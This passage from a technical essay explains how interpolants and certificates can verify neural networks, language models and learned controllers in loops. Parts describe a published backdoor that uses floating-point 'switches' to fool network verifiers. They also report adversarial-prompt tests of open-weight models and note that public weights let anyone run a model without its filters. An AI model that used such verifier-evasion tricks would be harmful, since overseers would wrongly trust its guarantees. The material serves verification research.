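| x1 + 0.5x2 ≤ 1.6, from tanh z ≤ z | 55% |
| x1 + 0.5x2 ≤ 2.194, from the better line | 83.8% |
| Exact safe set | 83.9% |

We could choose such a good line only because we knew where the safe set ended. In a network with hundreds of tanh neurons, a tool has to choose a line for each neuron without this knowledge, and the errors add up from layer to layer. The tool can reduce these errors by using several lines per neuron or splitting the neuron's range, but the solver then has more constraints or cases to handle.

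The formula x1 + 0.5x2 ≤ 1.6 is as easy to read as one for a ReLU network, but easier to misunderstand. An engineer might assume that the controller becomes unsafe above 1.6, when that number comes from the approximation. Listing the bounds on tanh next to the interpolant would help. A checker needs them as well, because Farkas coefficients prove only the linear steps. The checker could accept a fixed list of proven bounds, much as Marabou's checker accepts a fixed list of rules for ReLU neurons.

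### Bounds that are valid only in part of the domain

Network verifiers usually calculate their bounds from the input region, since a narrower range allows a tighter bound. Such bounds are fine for a verdict about that region, but they can produce an invalid interpolant. In the tanh controller's original operating region, z is at most 0.75, so tanh z is below 0.64 and u is below 1.28. If a tool replaces the controller in B with u ≤ 1.28, B′ contradicts itself because it also requires u > 1.6. The interpolant is then "true", which would certify every input in the domain, even though the input (2, 2) gives an output of about 1.81, above the 1.6 limit.

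This version of B′ is a mistake because B does not imply it. The bound u ≤ 1.28 depends on the operating region, which is in A. One remedy is to calculate bounds only from the input limits in B. Another is to state the bound with its condition, "if z ≤ 0.75, then u ≤ 1.28". B implies this statement, and it leads to the correct interpolant x1 + 0.5x2 ≤ 1.5.

### Whole numbers with a fixed number of bits

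To save memory and power, engineers often quantise a trained network, which means converting its numbers to small integers, usually of 8 bits. SMT solvers can represent these integers as bit-vectors, which are fixed-length strings of bits. Bit-vector arithmetic wraps around when a result is too large, so 200 + 100 is 44 in 8 bits.

Bit-vector problems are decidable because there are only finitely many values to consider. Quantifier-free interpolants always exist too, since each bit is a true-or-false variable. But Isac and colleagues note that verifying quantised networks against bit-vector properties is PSPACE-hard, which most computer scientists believe is harder than NP-complete. Bit-vector arithmetic also wraps around, so adding two true inequalities can give a false one, and we cannot use Farkas coefficients without first ruling out overflow.

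The usual method is bit-blasting. The solver rewrites the arithmetic as a circuit of true-or-false variables, and a SAT solver refutes the result. McMillan's rules then give an interpolant over individual bits. For an 8-bit number x with bits b7 to b0, the condition x < 100 becomes

not b7, and (not b6, or not b5, or (not b4 and not b3 and not b2)).

Few people would recognise this as x < 100. Niemetz and Preiner therefore extended the solver Bitwuzla to convert such formulas back into statements about whole numbers and simplify them. In their example, which uses two-bit numbers, one interpolant is "x2 is not 00". An interpolant for an earlier cut requires the top bit to be 0 after padding x1 to four bits and adding 1111. This is equivalent to "x1 is not 00", so the simplification does not always find the readable form.

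Other solvers try to avoid working with individual bits. SMTInterpol and Princess translate bit-vectors into nonlinear integer arithmetic. MathSAT tries several methods, including linear integer arithmetic, and returns a formula over bits if they fail. Niemetz and Preiner tested Bitwuzla's interpolants in model checkers, not on neural networks.

Bit-vectors have an advantage for checking because the main part of the proof is ordinary resolution. CaDiCaL, the SAT solver that Bitwuzla uses, can record the resolution steps behind every learned clause, which adds about 5 per cent to the solving time on average. Every clause it adds also follows from the others, which removes one of the obstacles to interpolating from modern proof logs. The checker still has to confirm that the circuit correctly represents the arithmetic.

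### Proofs about real numbers and networks that round

Most networks run in floating-point arithmetic, which stores a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after every operation. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of its terms. In the common 32-bit format, 2^24 + 1 rounds to 2^24, so 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 0 when calculated from left to right. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1.

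SMT solvers can encode floating-point arithmetic exactly, but Kolárik and colleagues say that sound solving and interpolation are much more challenging for it than for linear arithmetic. The encoding turns every addition in the network into a small circuit that aligns two numbers, adds them and rounds the result. Bitwuzla can solve floating-point problems, but its new interpolation method covers only bit-vectors.

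Tools therefore tend to prove the property for real numbers and assume that it also holds for the deployed network. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* gives several reasons to doubt this. Jia and Rinard developed a search for floating-point inputs that violate a property proven over the real numbers. Conversely, a counterexample over the real numbers may not exist in the deployed network. The order of operations is also hard to know in advance, because parallel hardware can vary it and some software switches between algorithms for the same convolution. Most mathematical libraries also only approximate tanh.

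Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed how large the difference can be by inserting hidden switches into a network that recognises handwritten digits. One switch calculates 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, so its output depends on whether the computer uses 32-bit or 64-bit numbers. Others detect the order in which the computer adds the terms of a long sum. When a switch is triggered, the network gives wrong answers.

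With the 32-bit switch, the network classified 98.11 per cent of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 per cent in 32-bit arithmetic. Processing images one at a time on a graphics processor triggered one of the order-based switches, but processing ten together did not, so changing the batch size alone could completely change the network's behaviour.

The team then ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on the first 100 test images. Every configuration gave false guarantees for a network whose switch responds to the number format. They all detected the easiest order-based switch, four detected a harder one, and none detected the hardest. The eight environments the team tried never triggered that last switch, but some permitted orders of addition would.

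These networks were built to defeat verifiers, so the results do not show how often ordinary networks violate properties proved about them, but they do show that the verifiers' guarantees do not cover the deployed network. A checker with exact arithmetic, such as the one in Imandra, would not help, because it would confirm a correct proof about the exact-arithmetic version of the network rather than the deployed one.

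### Allowing for rounding errors

The argument about simpler problems also leads to a remedy. If we can prove that the deployed controller's output is always within 0.01 of the exact value, we can replace the deployed controller in B with the exact one plus an error of up to 0.01. With the bound tanh z ≤ z, this gives u ≤ x1 + 0.5x2 + 0.01, and the weakest interpolant becomes x1 + 0.5x2 ≤ 1.59. This interpolant still covers the whole operating region and is valid for the deployed controller.

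The difficulty is proving the error bound. For sums, numerical analysis provides a bound that holds for every order of addition. In 32-bit arithmetic, the error of a sum of n numbers is at most about (n − 1) × 2^−24 times the sum of their absolute values. For 50 numbers whose absolute values add up to 10, this is about 0.00003. For 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, it is about 4, which is large enough to cover both 0 and 1. A proof that used this bound would fail on the manipulated networks instead of giving a false guarantee.

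But the bound assumes the worst case for every sum, and later layers can amplify the errors of earlier ones, so it may be too loose for a deep network. Software that uses a different algorithm for convolutions would need a separate bound. Szász and colleagues expect that sound verifiers will need strong assumptions about the deployment environment, such as a fixed order of operations that the verifier can follow exactly.

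Fixed-point arithmetic, which represents fractions as scaled integers, is an alternative to floating-point. Integer addition gives the same result in any order if no sum overflows, and the rounding errors from scaling have known bounds. A quantised network may therefore be easier to certify as it will run, though it may be harder for a solver to handle.

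## What if the learned model cannot be written as a usable formula?

All the interpolants described so far depend on a formula for the learned component. Any network with fixed weights, even a large language model, has one because it performs a finite number of calculations on an input of limited length. But the formula may be too large to solve, or the people who need the certificate may not have the weights. The safety property may also concern something no formula describes, such as whether a pedestrian is on the road.

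### Size, access and missing specifications

When the weights are available, the usual obstacle is size. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, studied verifiers that need the whole calculation to fit on one graphics processor. In their test, a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons needed about 4 GB for its weights and almost 27 GB during verification. Splitting the work between two processors halved the memory needed on each, but in deeper networks this method required cruder bounds, which were off by 750 or more on one six-layer network. A second method left the bounds unchanged and reduced peak memory by 34 to 39 per cent. Adding processors does not reduce the number of phase combinations.

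A company that uses a model through an online interface can send inputs and read outputs, but it has no weights to encode. The developer could still produce a certificate. But as Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, a verifier that can only query a model may have to try every input, because the model could misbehave on any input the verifier skips. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10^47 inputs of ten tokens.

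A model that keeps learning has a formula at every moment, but a certificate for that formula does not cover the model after its weights change. Treating the weights as variables would cover many versions at once, but the formula would no longer be in linear arithmetic.

More computing power or better access cannot supply a missing specification. The encoding of a pedestrian detector describes what the network does with pixel values, but whether a pedestrian is present is a fact about the street. Nobody has a formula for the images that show a pedestrian, and anyone who had one could use it as the detector.

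### A surrogate and its error bound

An engineer who cannot encode a model can fit a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates it. Suppose outputs above 1.6 are unsafe, and a solver proves that the surrogate's output s is at most 1.5 throughout the operating region. The real output u is then safe if it never differs from s by more than 0.1. In the interpolation problem, A contains the region and the surrogate, and B contains |u − s| ≤ 0.1 and u > 1.6. B implies s > 1.5, so s ≤ 1.5 is an interpolant.

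The solver has proved a fact only about s, and the error bound, which must hold for every input in the region, is an unproved premise. If the error is 0.12 at an input where s is 1.5, the real output can reach 1.62. Comparing the two models on test inputs cannot rule out such an error. The linear bounds for the tanh controller were theorems, so the interpolant also held for the real controller, but there is usually no such theorem for a model behind an interface.

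Agarwal and colleagues propose a weighted automaton as a surrogate for a language model. This is a machine with finitely many states that assigns a number, such as a probability, to every string of tokens. Their method starts from a one-layer transformer, evaluates it on every combination of a short beginning and a short ending, and then compresses the table of results. The table grows very quickly as the beginnings and endings get longer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion two-token beginnings.

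They also describe a statistical test that needs only samples of the model's output to check, at a chosen level of confidence, whether the model's distribution over strings is within a distance ε of an automaton's. The distance is the sum of the differences in probability over all strings, so the probability of any kind of output differs by at most ε/2. If the automaton never produces a forbidden string and ε is 0.01, a model within that distance produces one at most 0.5 per cent of the time. The test can therefore bound how often the model produces forbidden strings, but it cannot show that the model never does.

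The error bound becomes unnecessary if the surrogate replaces the model. *Inverse Abstraction of Neural Networks Using Symbolic Interpolation* (2019) does this with a network that balances a pole on a moving cart by pushing the cart left or right. Dathathri, Gao and Murray worked backwards from the output "left", one layer at a time. At each layer, they used the method from *Beautiful Interpolants* to find a simple formula that covers every value leading to "left" and excludes sampled values that lead to "right". The final formula has only two inequalities, joined by "or". A controller using this formula instead of the network got the same perfect score.

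Unlike a surrogate fitted to examples, this formula is also a proven over-approximation of the inputs for which the network chooses "left". But the method needs the network's weights, and in a smaller experiment its running time grew exponentially with the number of neurons in each layer.

### Assuming a contract

A contract is a list of properties that the rest of a system may assume about a component. The solver treats the component as unknown apart from these properties, so the component's size no longer matters.

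Consider a car that must brake whenever an obstacle is within 20 metres. A learned component estimates the distance, and the car brakes if the estimate is 25 metres or less. Let d be the true distance and e the estimate. The contract states that the component never overestimates by more than 3 metres:

- A: e ≤ d + 3
- B: d ≤ 20 and e > 25

B describes a failure in which an obstacle is close and the car does not brake. The Farkas interpolant, e − d ≤ 3, only repeats the contract. The dual interpolant, e − d ≤ 5, is more useful because it shows that the car would still be safe if the component overestimated the distance by up to 5 metres. The dual decomposed interpolant, "d > 20 or e ≤ 25", is exactly the condition the component must meet for the car to avoid this failure.

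An engineer could give a supplier one of these weaker formulas as a requirement. It would apply both to a model behind an interface and to one that keeps learning, although somebody would have to show that each new version satisfies it. The proof in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* follows the same principle. One lemma shows that the actual network has a certain property, and the other lemmas cover every function with that property, so they remain valid when the network changes.

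The contract is still unproved, because nothing in the formula connects the number d to a real obstacle or to the pixels that the component receives. The certificate establishes that the car brakes if the estimates are accurate enough. Evidence that they are accurate has to come from comparing them with measured distances.

A contract can also contain an easily missed assumption that the component always gives the same output for the same input, because solvers usually represent an unknown component as a function. A chatbot that samples its words at random can answer the same prompt in different ways, so its contract must allow several answers.

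### Solvers that query the component

Polgreen, Reynolds and Seshia (2021), in *Satisfiability and Synthesis Modulo Oracles*, let the solver run a component that it cannot analyse. They call such a component an oracle. The solver repeats two steps:

1. It looks for a solution that is consistent with the formula and with all the oracle's answers so far. If there is none, it returns "unsatisfiable" together with the recorded answers.
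2. If it finds a candidate solution, it queries the oracle on the inputs in that candidate. If the real answers also make the formula true, the solution is genuine. Otherwise, the solver records the answers and returns to step 1.

Suppose the toy controller, y = max(x − 1, 0), is behind an interface that accepts only the inputs 0, 1 and 2, and an output of 2 or more is unsafe. The solver proposes an input with an unsafe output, and the oracle's answer contradicts it. After three queries, the solver has the outputs 0, 0 and 1, which are all below 2, so no solution remains. The last step is an ordinary refutation, and an interpolating solver could extract the interpolant y ≤ 1 from it. The certificate would have to include the three answers, which a checker could confirm by repeating the queries.

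If x can be any real number between 0 and 2, this search never ends, because there is always another untested input. Polgreen and colleagues' guarantee that the search ends applies only when the oracle has finitely many possible inputs and the background theory is decidable. A contract can solve this problem. If it lets us assume that the controller's output y never falls as x rises, the single answer y = 1 at x = 2 proves that y ≤ 1 for the whole range.

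The solver Delphi solved nine of twelve mathematical puzzles about prime, square and triangular numbers, while the ordinary solver CVC4 solved five. In these puzzles, the oracle is a short program that is easy to run but awkward to write as a formula, such as a test for prime numbers. The experiments did not include neural networks.

Queries would be more powerful if one answer could cover many inputs. *DPNL* (2026) describes oracles for symbolic programs that accept values for only some of the variables and can report that the result is the same whatever values the rest take. But ordinary interfaces to learned models accept only complete inputs.

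### A verified guard

A guard is a small program that checks or changes a component's output before it takes effect. If the component outputs u and the guard passes on y = min(u, 1.5), then y is at most 1.5 whatever the component does. With the guard in A and y > 1.6 in B, y ≤ 1.5 is an interpolant. Unlike a proof that uses the surrogate or the contract, this proof needs no assumption about the component, so it also covers a model that is very large, inaccessible or still learning.

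The guard can enforce only properties it can calculate from what it observes. It can block an email that contains an address from a fixed list, but it would need another detector to check for a pedestrian. It also needs a safe alternative when it intervenes. Limiting a car's steering angle may still send the car off the road, so a guard for a moving system needs an argument that the whole control loop is safe.

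An interpolant can serve as a runtime monitor. In a second experiment, Dathathri and colleagues studied a network that controls a three-link swimming robot. They computed an interpolant that covers every state in which the network could apply a large torque. The monitor receives sensor readings with an error of up to 0.1 and raises an alarm if any state within 0.1 of the reading satisfies the interpolant. It cannot miss a large torque within the modelled range, but it may give false alarms. Each check took 0.14 seconds on average, which may be too slow for some robots. The team notes that running checks in parallel would be faster.

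Guards also work only while they stay in place. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) points out that anyone who downloads a language model with public weights can run it without its filters.

### What 3,000 clean samples establish

If nobody can prove a contract, the remaining evidence is statistical. Suppose we run a component on 3,000 independent inputs, drawn from the conditions in which it will operate, and find no violations. If the true violation rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^3000. This equals 0.001 when p is about 0.0023, so we can state with 99.9 per cent confidence that the violation rate is below about 0.23 per cent.

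The confidence describes the test procedure. If the true violation rate were above 0.23 per cent, fewer than one in a thousand such tests would find no violations. A rate just below that limit could still mean about 2,300 violations in a million uses. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, we would need about 6.9 million samples, all without violations.

The calculation also assumes that the model stays the same and that test inputs follow the same distribution as inputs in use. An attacker searches for bad inputs rather than drawing them from that distribution, so a violation rate of one in a million gives little protection if the attacker can find a violating input. Someone also has to recognise each violation, which is again a problem when the specification is missing.

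Sampling works well with contracts. In the braking example, the interpolant proves that the car can fail to brake for a close obstacle only if the distance estimate violates the contract. If tests show that the estimate violates the contract in fewer than 0.23 per cent of cases, the same bound applies to the car's failures to brake for a close obstacle.

### Bayesian interpolants

McMillan's 2020 paper brings probability into the interpolant itself. A is the input, such as an image, and B is now the network's prediction instead of something that contradicts A. A Bayesian interpolant is a formula I that satisfies two conditions for a chosen probability α:

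- P(I given A) ≥ α,
- P(B given I) ≥ α.

The user chooses which variables may appear in the interpolant I, normally the activations of one hidden layer. A and B do not have to share these variables, because the data distribution connects A and B.

McMillan's program learns I from examples. To explain why a network classified an image as a 7, the program checks each unit in the layer and finds a threshold satisfied by the image and by at least 55 per cent of the other images classified as 7. It keeps the threshold that best predicts a 7, discards the training images that fail it, and repeats the search, gradually lowering the 55 per cent requirement. It stops when at least 98 per cent of the remaining images are classified as 7.

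The network was 98.2 per cent accurate on handwritten digits, and the program learned from 20,000 training images. Across 1,000 explanations for all ten digits, the formulas were about as short and precise as those for 7. But on average, a formula for 7 covered only 12.3 per cent of the images that the network classified as 7, so each formula describes a particular way of looking like a 7.

McMillan then applied the method again to explain the hidden-layer conditions in terms of pixels. These formulas used 12.4 of the 784 pixels on average. For sevens, they typically picked out the corner at the top right and the dark area around it, which is much easier to understand than a list of hidden units. But 51 per cent of the formulas held for none of the 40,000 test images, so their precision is unknown. The others had an average precision of 99.6 per cent.

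The method gives up the guarantee for the individual case, because even a very precise formula can have exceptions. We can conclude that P(B given A) is at least α² only if A and B are conditionally independent given I, and we have no reason to expect this in a network. McMillan also warns that the units in the formula may be correlated with the prediction without helping to cause it. The space explanations of Labbaf and colleagues are usually much longer, but they have no exceptions.

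A Bayesian interpolant could still be a good starting point for a proof. Gopinath and colleagues' layer properties also began as patterns in data and became guarantees once a solver proved them. If the network is too large for the solver, the pattern remains a statistical rule.

McMillan's work continued as nnitp, a program for networks that classify images. Its manual lists an option to combine several interpolants, and its documentation describes the method's assumptions as "possibly unjustified". Other researchers have built statistical models of hidden activations without interpolants. *Abstraction and Symbolic Execution of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) uses a network of conditional probabilities to estimate how input features affect hidden features and outputs. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes explaining a network's behaviour with much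 richer models of its activations, but leaves developing them to future work.

### How far do guarantees reach for large language models?

Language models combine all three obstacles. They are very large, many are available only through an interface, and there is no complete specification of "harmful". According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), SMT solvers and abstract interpretation (which tracks ranges of possible values) still apply only to small networks.

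Guarantees that cover whole regions of inputs exist for parts of a model. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) studies single attention heads, the parts of a transformer that collect information from earlier tokens. A head compares a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each token it can read, and uses softmax to turn the scores into weights for an average. Ataei proved that if the query is fixed, an algorithm can efficiently calculate the exact worst case, so softmax is not the main difficulty. If both the query and the keys can vary, their product makes the problem NP-hard even with two tokens.

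Ataei's method calculates a limit on how far an attention head's output can move in response to small numerical changes in its inputs. On all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, the limits were tighter than those from standard bound propagation, typically by a factor of four to twenty. Each limit applies to only one head. A guarantee about the text that the whole model generates would require combining the limits across twelve layers.

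Wadhwa and colleagues obtained guarantees for whole models by fixing the prompt. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the possible responses form a tree. Their verifier, BEAVER, always explores the most probable unfinished branch and uses an oracle to decide whether each complete response is acceptable. Suppose the acceptable responses found so far have total probability 0.6, the unacceptable ones 0.1, and the unexplored branches 0.3. The probability of an acceptable response is then between 0.6 and 0.9. These bounds are valid whenever the search stops, and anyone with the weights can recompute them.

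The team tested five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on toxic text, insecure code and leaked email addresses. They called a prompt risky if BEAVER proved that more than 10 per cent of responses were unacceptable, and safe if it proved that at least 90 per cent were acceptable. The table gives the results for toxic text on 300 prompts, many designed to provoke bad behaviour. For comparison, the last column shows how many prompts remained undecided when the team sampled complete responses and added up their probabilities.

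| Model | Risky | Safe | Undecided | Undecided with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 281 | 1 | 18 | 248 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 262 | 0 | 38 | 268 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 93 | 74 | 133 | 232 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 279 | 1 | 20 | 266 |

BEAVER took about two minutes per prompt, but only for responses of up to 32 tokens, or 16 in the test with email addresses. The number of branches grows quickly with length, so a full page of text would be much harder. The bounds also apply only to the model's standard random sampling, and what they mean depends on the oracle. For toxicity, the oracle was a learned classifier, so BEAVER's bounds describe how often that classifier would flag a response, which may differ from how often a person would.

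To go beyond individual prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues randomly sampled 300 from a large collection of requests combined with adversarial instructions. With 95 per cent confidence, at least 42 per cent of the collection's prompts about email addresses were risky for every model. The bounds for each sampled prompt are proven, but the result for the whole collection is a statistical inference and does not extend to prompts outside it.

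They also tested two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In the test for insecure code, the reasoning included a draft of the answer. BEAVER proved that the final answer was risky for 22 per cent of the acceptable drafts from one model and 49 per cent from the other. A contract that infers a safe answer from safe reasoning would therefore have failed often.

None of these results covers every prompt for a complete language model. A guard program can cover every prompt when the property concerns an action rather than the meaning of a text. If the guard refuses any payment above 100 dollars, "payment ≤ 100" holds for every prompt and every version of the model, and the solver can prove it from the guard's formula alone.

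## Can interpolants certify a learned controller that acts in a loop?

When a component steers a car or regulates a reactor, each of its decisions affects the situations it meets next. Its certificate therefore has to cover every run of the whole system, however long. Checking each decision separately, as a guard can do to enforce a payment limit, is not enough.

### Safe decisions, unsafe runs

Consider a system whose state is a single number x. At each step, a controller reads x and outputs u, and the next state is

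x′ = 1.2x + u.

Without the controller, x would move 20 per cent further from zero at every step. The controller is a small network with two ReLU neurons:

u = −0.5·ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(x − 1.5).

Every run starts with x between 0 and 1, and any state with x ≥ 2 is unsafe. The phases of the two neurons give three cases:

| State | Output u | Next state x′ |
|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 0 | 0 | 1.2x |
| 0 < x ≤ 1.5 | −0.5x | 0.7x |
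| x > 1.5 | 1.5x − 3 | 2.7x − 3 |

A network verifier could prove that u ≤ 0 for every x up to 2, so the controller never pushes x towards the unsafe region. But at x = 1.9 its output is only −0.15, which is too weak to offset the growth, so the next state is 2.13.

Looking one step ahead isn't enough. From x = 1.8, the next state is 1.86, which is safe, but the one after that is 2.022, which is unsafe. From x = 1.77, the system becomes unsafe after four steps.

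*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) distinguishes between step-wise methods, which analyse a single decision, and multi-step methods, which analyse the controller together with its environment. In one of its examples, a robot must not drive forward when there is an obstacle directly ahead. A verifier can prove that a single decision obeys this rule without modelling the robot's movement, but the proof doesn't rule out a collision after the robot turns. Step-wise tools are the most mature, and only three of the approaches compared in the survey cover more than one step.

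### Three conditions for runs of any length

An inductive invariant is a condition on the state that

1. holds in every starting state,
2. still holds after any step that begins in a state where it holds,
3. excludes every unsafe state.

The first two conditions guarantee that the invariant holds throughout every run, and the third then guarantees that no run becomes unsafe. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Zhou and Tripakis, 2023) applies this method to neural controllers.

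For the one-dimensional controller, x ≤ 1 is an inductive invariant. It holds at the start and excludes x ≥ 2. If x ≤ 0, the next state is at most 0, and if x is between 0 and 1, the next state is at most 0.7. Each step therefore preserves x ≤ 1, so the bound holds for runs of every length.

The condition x < 2 also holds throughout every run from the starting states, but it isn't inductive because it allows 1.9, which leads to 2.13. No run reaches 1.9, but a checker would need a proof of that before it could accept x < 2.

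Monniaux describes how tools check the second condition for loops in ordinary programs. They write a formula in which the invariant holds before one pass through the loop and fails after it, then ask a solver to show that the formula has no solution. For a controller, this formula contains one copy of the network, whereas a formula for a run of 100 steps contains 100 copies and does not cover any later steps.

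### From an unrolled run to an invariant

McMillan's 2003 procedure uses interpolants to look for an inductive invariant. It maintains a formula S for the states covered so far, which is initially the start condition, and repeats three steps:

1. Put S and one step of the system into A. Put into B the requirement that the new state, or some state within a chosen number of further steps, is unsafe.
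2. If A and B conflict, compute an interpolant I, which describes the new state.
3. If I implies S, stop. Otherwise, replace S with "S or I" and repeat.

When the procedure stops, S is an inductive invariant. The interpolant I covers every state reachable from S in one step, and I implies S, so no step leaves S. Each interpolant also excludes the unsafe states, because it contradicts B.

If A and B do not conflict, some solution satisfies both. When S is still the start condition, that solution is a real unsafe run. After interpolants have enlarged S, the solution may begin in an added state that no real run reaches, so the procedure restarts and checks more steps.

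For the one-dimensional controller, it is enough to look at only the new state. A contains 0 ≤ x0 ≤ 1 and one step, and B contains x1 ≥ 2. From these starting states, x1 = 0.7x0, so the bound x0 ≤ 1 gives the Farkas interpolant x1 ≤ 0.7. This interpolant does not imply the start condition because it allows negative numbers. S therefore becomes "0 ≤ x ≤ 1 or x ≤ 0.7", which simplifies to x ≤ 1.

In the second round, A contains x0 ≤ 1 instead. The solver now has an extra case, x0 ≤ 0, in which x1 ≤ 0. The interpolant is "x1 ≤ 0.7 or x1 ≤ 0", which simplifies to x1 ≤ 0.7 again. It implies x ≤ 1, so the procedure stops.

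A single refutation can also produce the whole invariant. Cutting a two-step run after each step gives the sequence interpolant x1 ≤ 0.7 and x2 ≤ 0.49. The second bound implies the first, so the sequence has stopped reaching new states. Joining the start condition and the first bound with "or" gives the invariant x ≤ 1 again. The same test works for longer sequences, as long as the refutation rules out an unsafe state at every moment of the run.

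### Weak interpolants can fail

The dual Farkas interpolant in the first round is x1 < 2, the negation of the unsafe condition. If the procedure uses it, S becomes x < 2. The second round then finds the solution x0 = 1.9 and x1 = 2.13, so the procedure has to start again with a longer lookahead.

This doesn't help if it keeps choosing the weakest interpolant, which excludes only those states that become unsafe within the period covered by B:

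| States covered by B | Weakest interpolant |
|---|---|
| The new state | x < 2 |
| The new state and one more | x < 1.852 |
| The new state and two more | x < 1.797 |
| The new state and three more | x < 1.777 |

The bounds approach 30/17 (about 1.765), the value at which x′ = x. Any state above that value eventually leads to an unsafe one, and every bound still allows some of these states. The procedure would therefore never finish, even though the controller is safe from all its starting states.

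Weak interpolants were the better choice for space explanations because they covered more inputs. A space explanation has to guarantee only one answer, so it can extend up to the class boundary. But an invariant also has to contain the next state for every state it covers, so each state added to it adds another next state that it must contain.

The strong interpolants fail for other systems. Suppose x′ = 0.5x + 0.5, the run starts at 0, and x ≥ 2 is again unsafe. The states are 0, 0.5, 0.75, 0.875, approaching 1. The Farkas interpolants are x ≤ 0.5, x ≤ 0.75, x ≤ 0.875 and so on, and each allows states that the previous one excluded, so the procedure never stops. The dual, x < 2, is inductive immediately because every state below 2 leads to a state below 1.5. A tool should therefore try interpolants of several strengths.

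It should also check directly whether each S is inductive. Another valid refutation for the two-neuron controller uses only u ≤ 0 for the starting states, which gives x1 ≤ 1.2. S becomes x ≤ 1.2, which is inductive because 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84. But if the next refutation also uses only u ≤ 0, its interpolant is x1 ≤ 1.44. This doesn't imply S, so the procedure continues even though S is already a valid certificate.

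McMillan proved that the procedure always finishes for circuits if it checks enough steps ahead. A circuit has finitely many states, so S cannot grow forever. This guarantee does not extend to states that are real numbers, as the two examples show.

### Invariants as certificates for hardware

Checking an inductive invariant does not require knowing how a tool found it. Chip verification already works this way. Since 2024, the Hardware Model Checking Competition has required tools in its bit-level safety track, where circuits consist of true-or-false signals, to provide a certificate for every answer.

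*Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition* (Froleyks, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes the certificate for a safe circuit as a second circuit with an inductive property. A SAT solver checks five conditions. Three establish that the second circuit can simulate every run of the original and that the original is safe if the second one is. The other two establish that the property holds at the start and that every step preserves it. A plain inductive invariant also fits this format.

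The 2024 track contained 319 problems. Checking all the certificates added 34 per cent to the running time of the winning tool, rIC3, and between 2 and 66 per cent to that of the other tools. More than 80 per cent of the certificates for safe circuits were less than twice the size of the circuit.

The tools remained competitive while producing certificates. On the problems from the 2020 competition, rIC3 solved 296 with confirmed certificates, taking at most an hour on each, including checking time. The 2020 winner, which produces no certificates, solved 261.

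The checks also found that 44 of the 1,536 certificates from the 2024 competition were wrong. Eight of those were supposed counterexamples for circuits that other tools had proved safe. Before the competition, the organisers tested the tools on many generated circuits, and every tool initially produced some invalid certificates.

Preiner, Froleyks and Biere (2025), in *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025*, report that tools submitted 992 certificates for proven properties of bit-level circuits and that nine of them were incorrect. In the bit-level tracks, solving the problems took 900 hours, and checking all the certificates and counterexamples took 33 hours. Biere, Froleyks and Preiner (2025), in a short report with the same title, say that certificates were optional for proofs of liveness properties, which require that something eventually happens.

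An invariant can still take a long time to check, because a SAT solver has to solve a new problem for each condition. Froleyks, Yu and Biere (2025) list a case in which rIC3 finished in 823 seconds, but the older solver MiniSat needed more than ten hours to check that each step preserved the property. The competition uses the much newer solver Kissat, which users have to trust unless another program checks its proofs.

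The same certificate format could work for a quantised controller if its environment also has a finite model, since both can then be written as circuits. The difficulty is the size of the circuits, because each multiplication in the network becomes many logic gates.

### Dividing the step between two tools

For controllers with real-valued weights, the second condition combines a network with a formula for the environment. General SMT solvers struggle with the network, while network verifiers usually cannot handle the environment's formula. Zhou and Tripakis therefore look for an intermediate formula, which they call a bridge, and prove two statements:

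- The invariant and the controller together imply the bridge.
- The bridge and the environment together imply that the invariant holds for the next state.

A network verifier checks the first statement, and an SMT solver checks the second. The bridge may refer to the current state and the controller's output. It is an interpolant if A contains the invariant and the controller, and B contains the environment and the negated invariant for the next state.

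The bridge usually has to mention the state as well as the output. For x ≤ 1, the controller's output is always between −0.5 and 0. This range alone is not enough, because x = 1 and u = 0 would give x′ = 1.2. The following bridge works:

(x ≤ 0.8 and u ≤ 0) or (0.8 < x ≤ 1 and u ≤ −0.4).

The first part guarantees that x′ ≤ 0.96, and the second that x′ ≤ 0.8.

Zhou and Tripakis construct such bridges automatically. Their algorithm first uses the network verifier to bound the controller's output over the whole invariant. If the SMT solver cannot complete the proof from those bounds, the algorithm divides the invariant into smaller regions and repeats the process. It can also detect some proposed invariants that are not inductive. For the proposed invariant x < 2, it might reach the region from 1.9 to 2, where u is at least −0.15. Every next state from there is at least 2.13, so the invariant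 is not inductive.

This method checked invariants for controllers with two layers of up to 1,024 neurons in seconds. When Zhou and Tripakis gave a solver the undivided formula, the solver timed out after an hour in every experiment with more than 56 neurons per layer. However, the user has to supply the invariant, and the algorithm may keep dividing regions forever when there are infinitely many states. The method could check an invariant found by interpolation.

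### Finding invariants for neural policies

Predicate abstraction can also find the invariant. A predicate is a simple condition on the state, such as x ≤ 1. The tool groups all states that satisfy the same predicates and determines which groups the system can reach from the start. If no reachable group contains an unsafe state, the system is safe, and joining the descriptions of the reachable groups with "or" gives an inductive invariant. For the one-dimensional controller, the predicate x ≤ 1 is enough, because no step leads from the group with x ≤ 1 to the group with x > 1.

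In *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann extended this method to neural policies, which are networks that choose one action from a fixed list. Each question about whether one group leads to another involves only one decision, so the solver never has to handle several copies of the network at once. But people had to choose the predicates by hand. The number of groups grew exponentially with the number of predicates, while using too few meant that each question covered a large input region and took a long time to answer.

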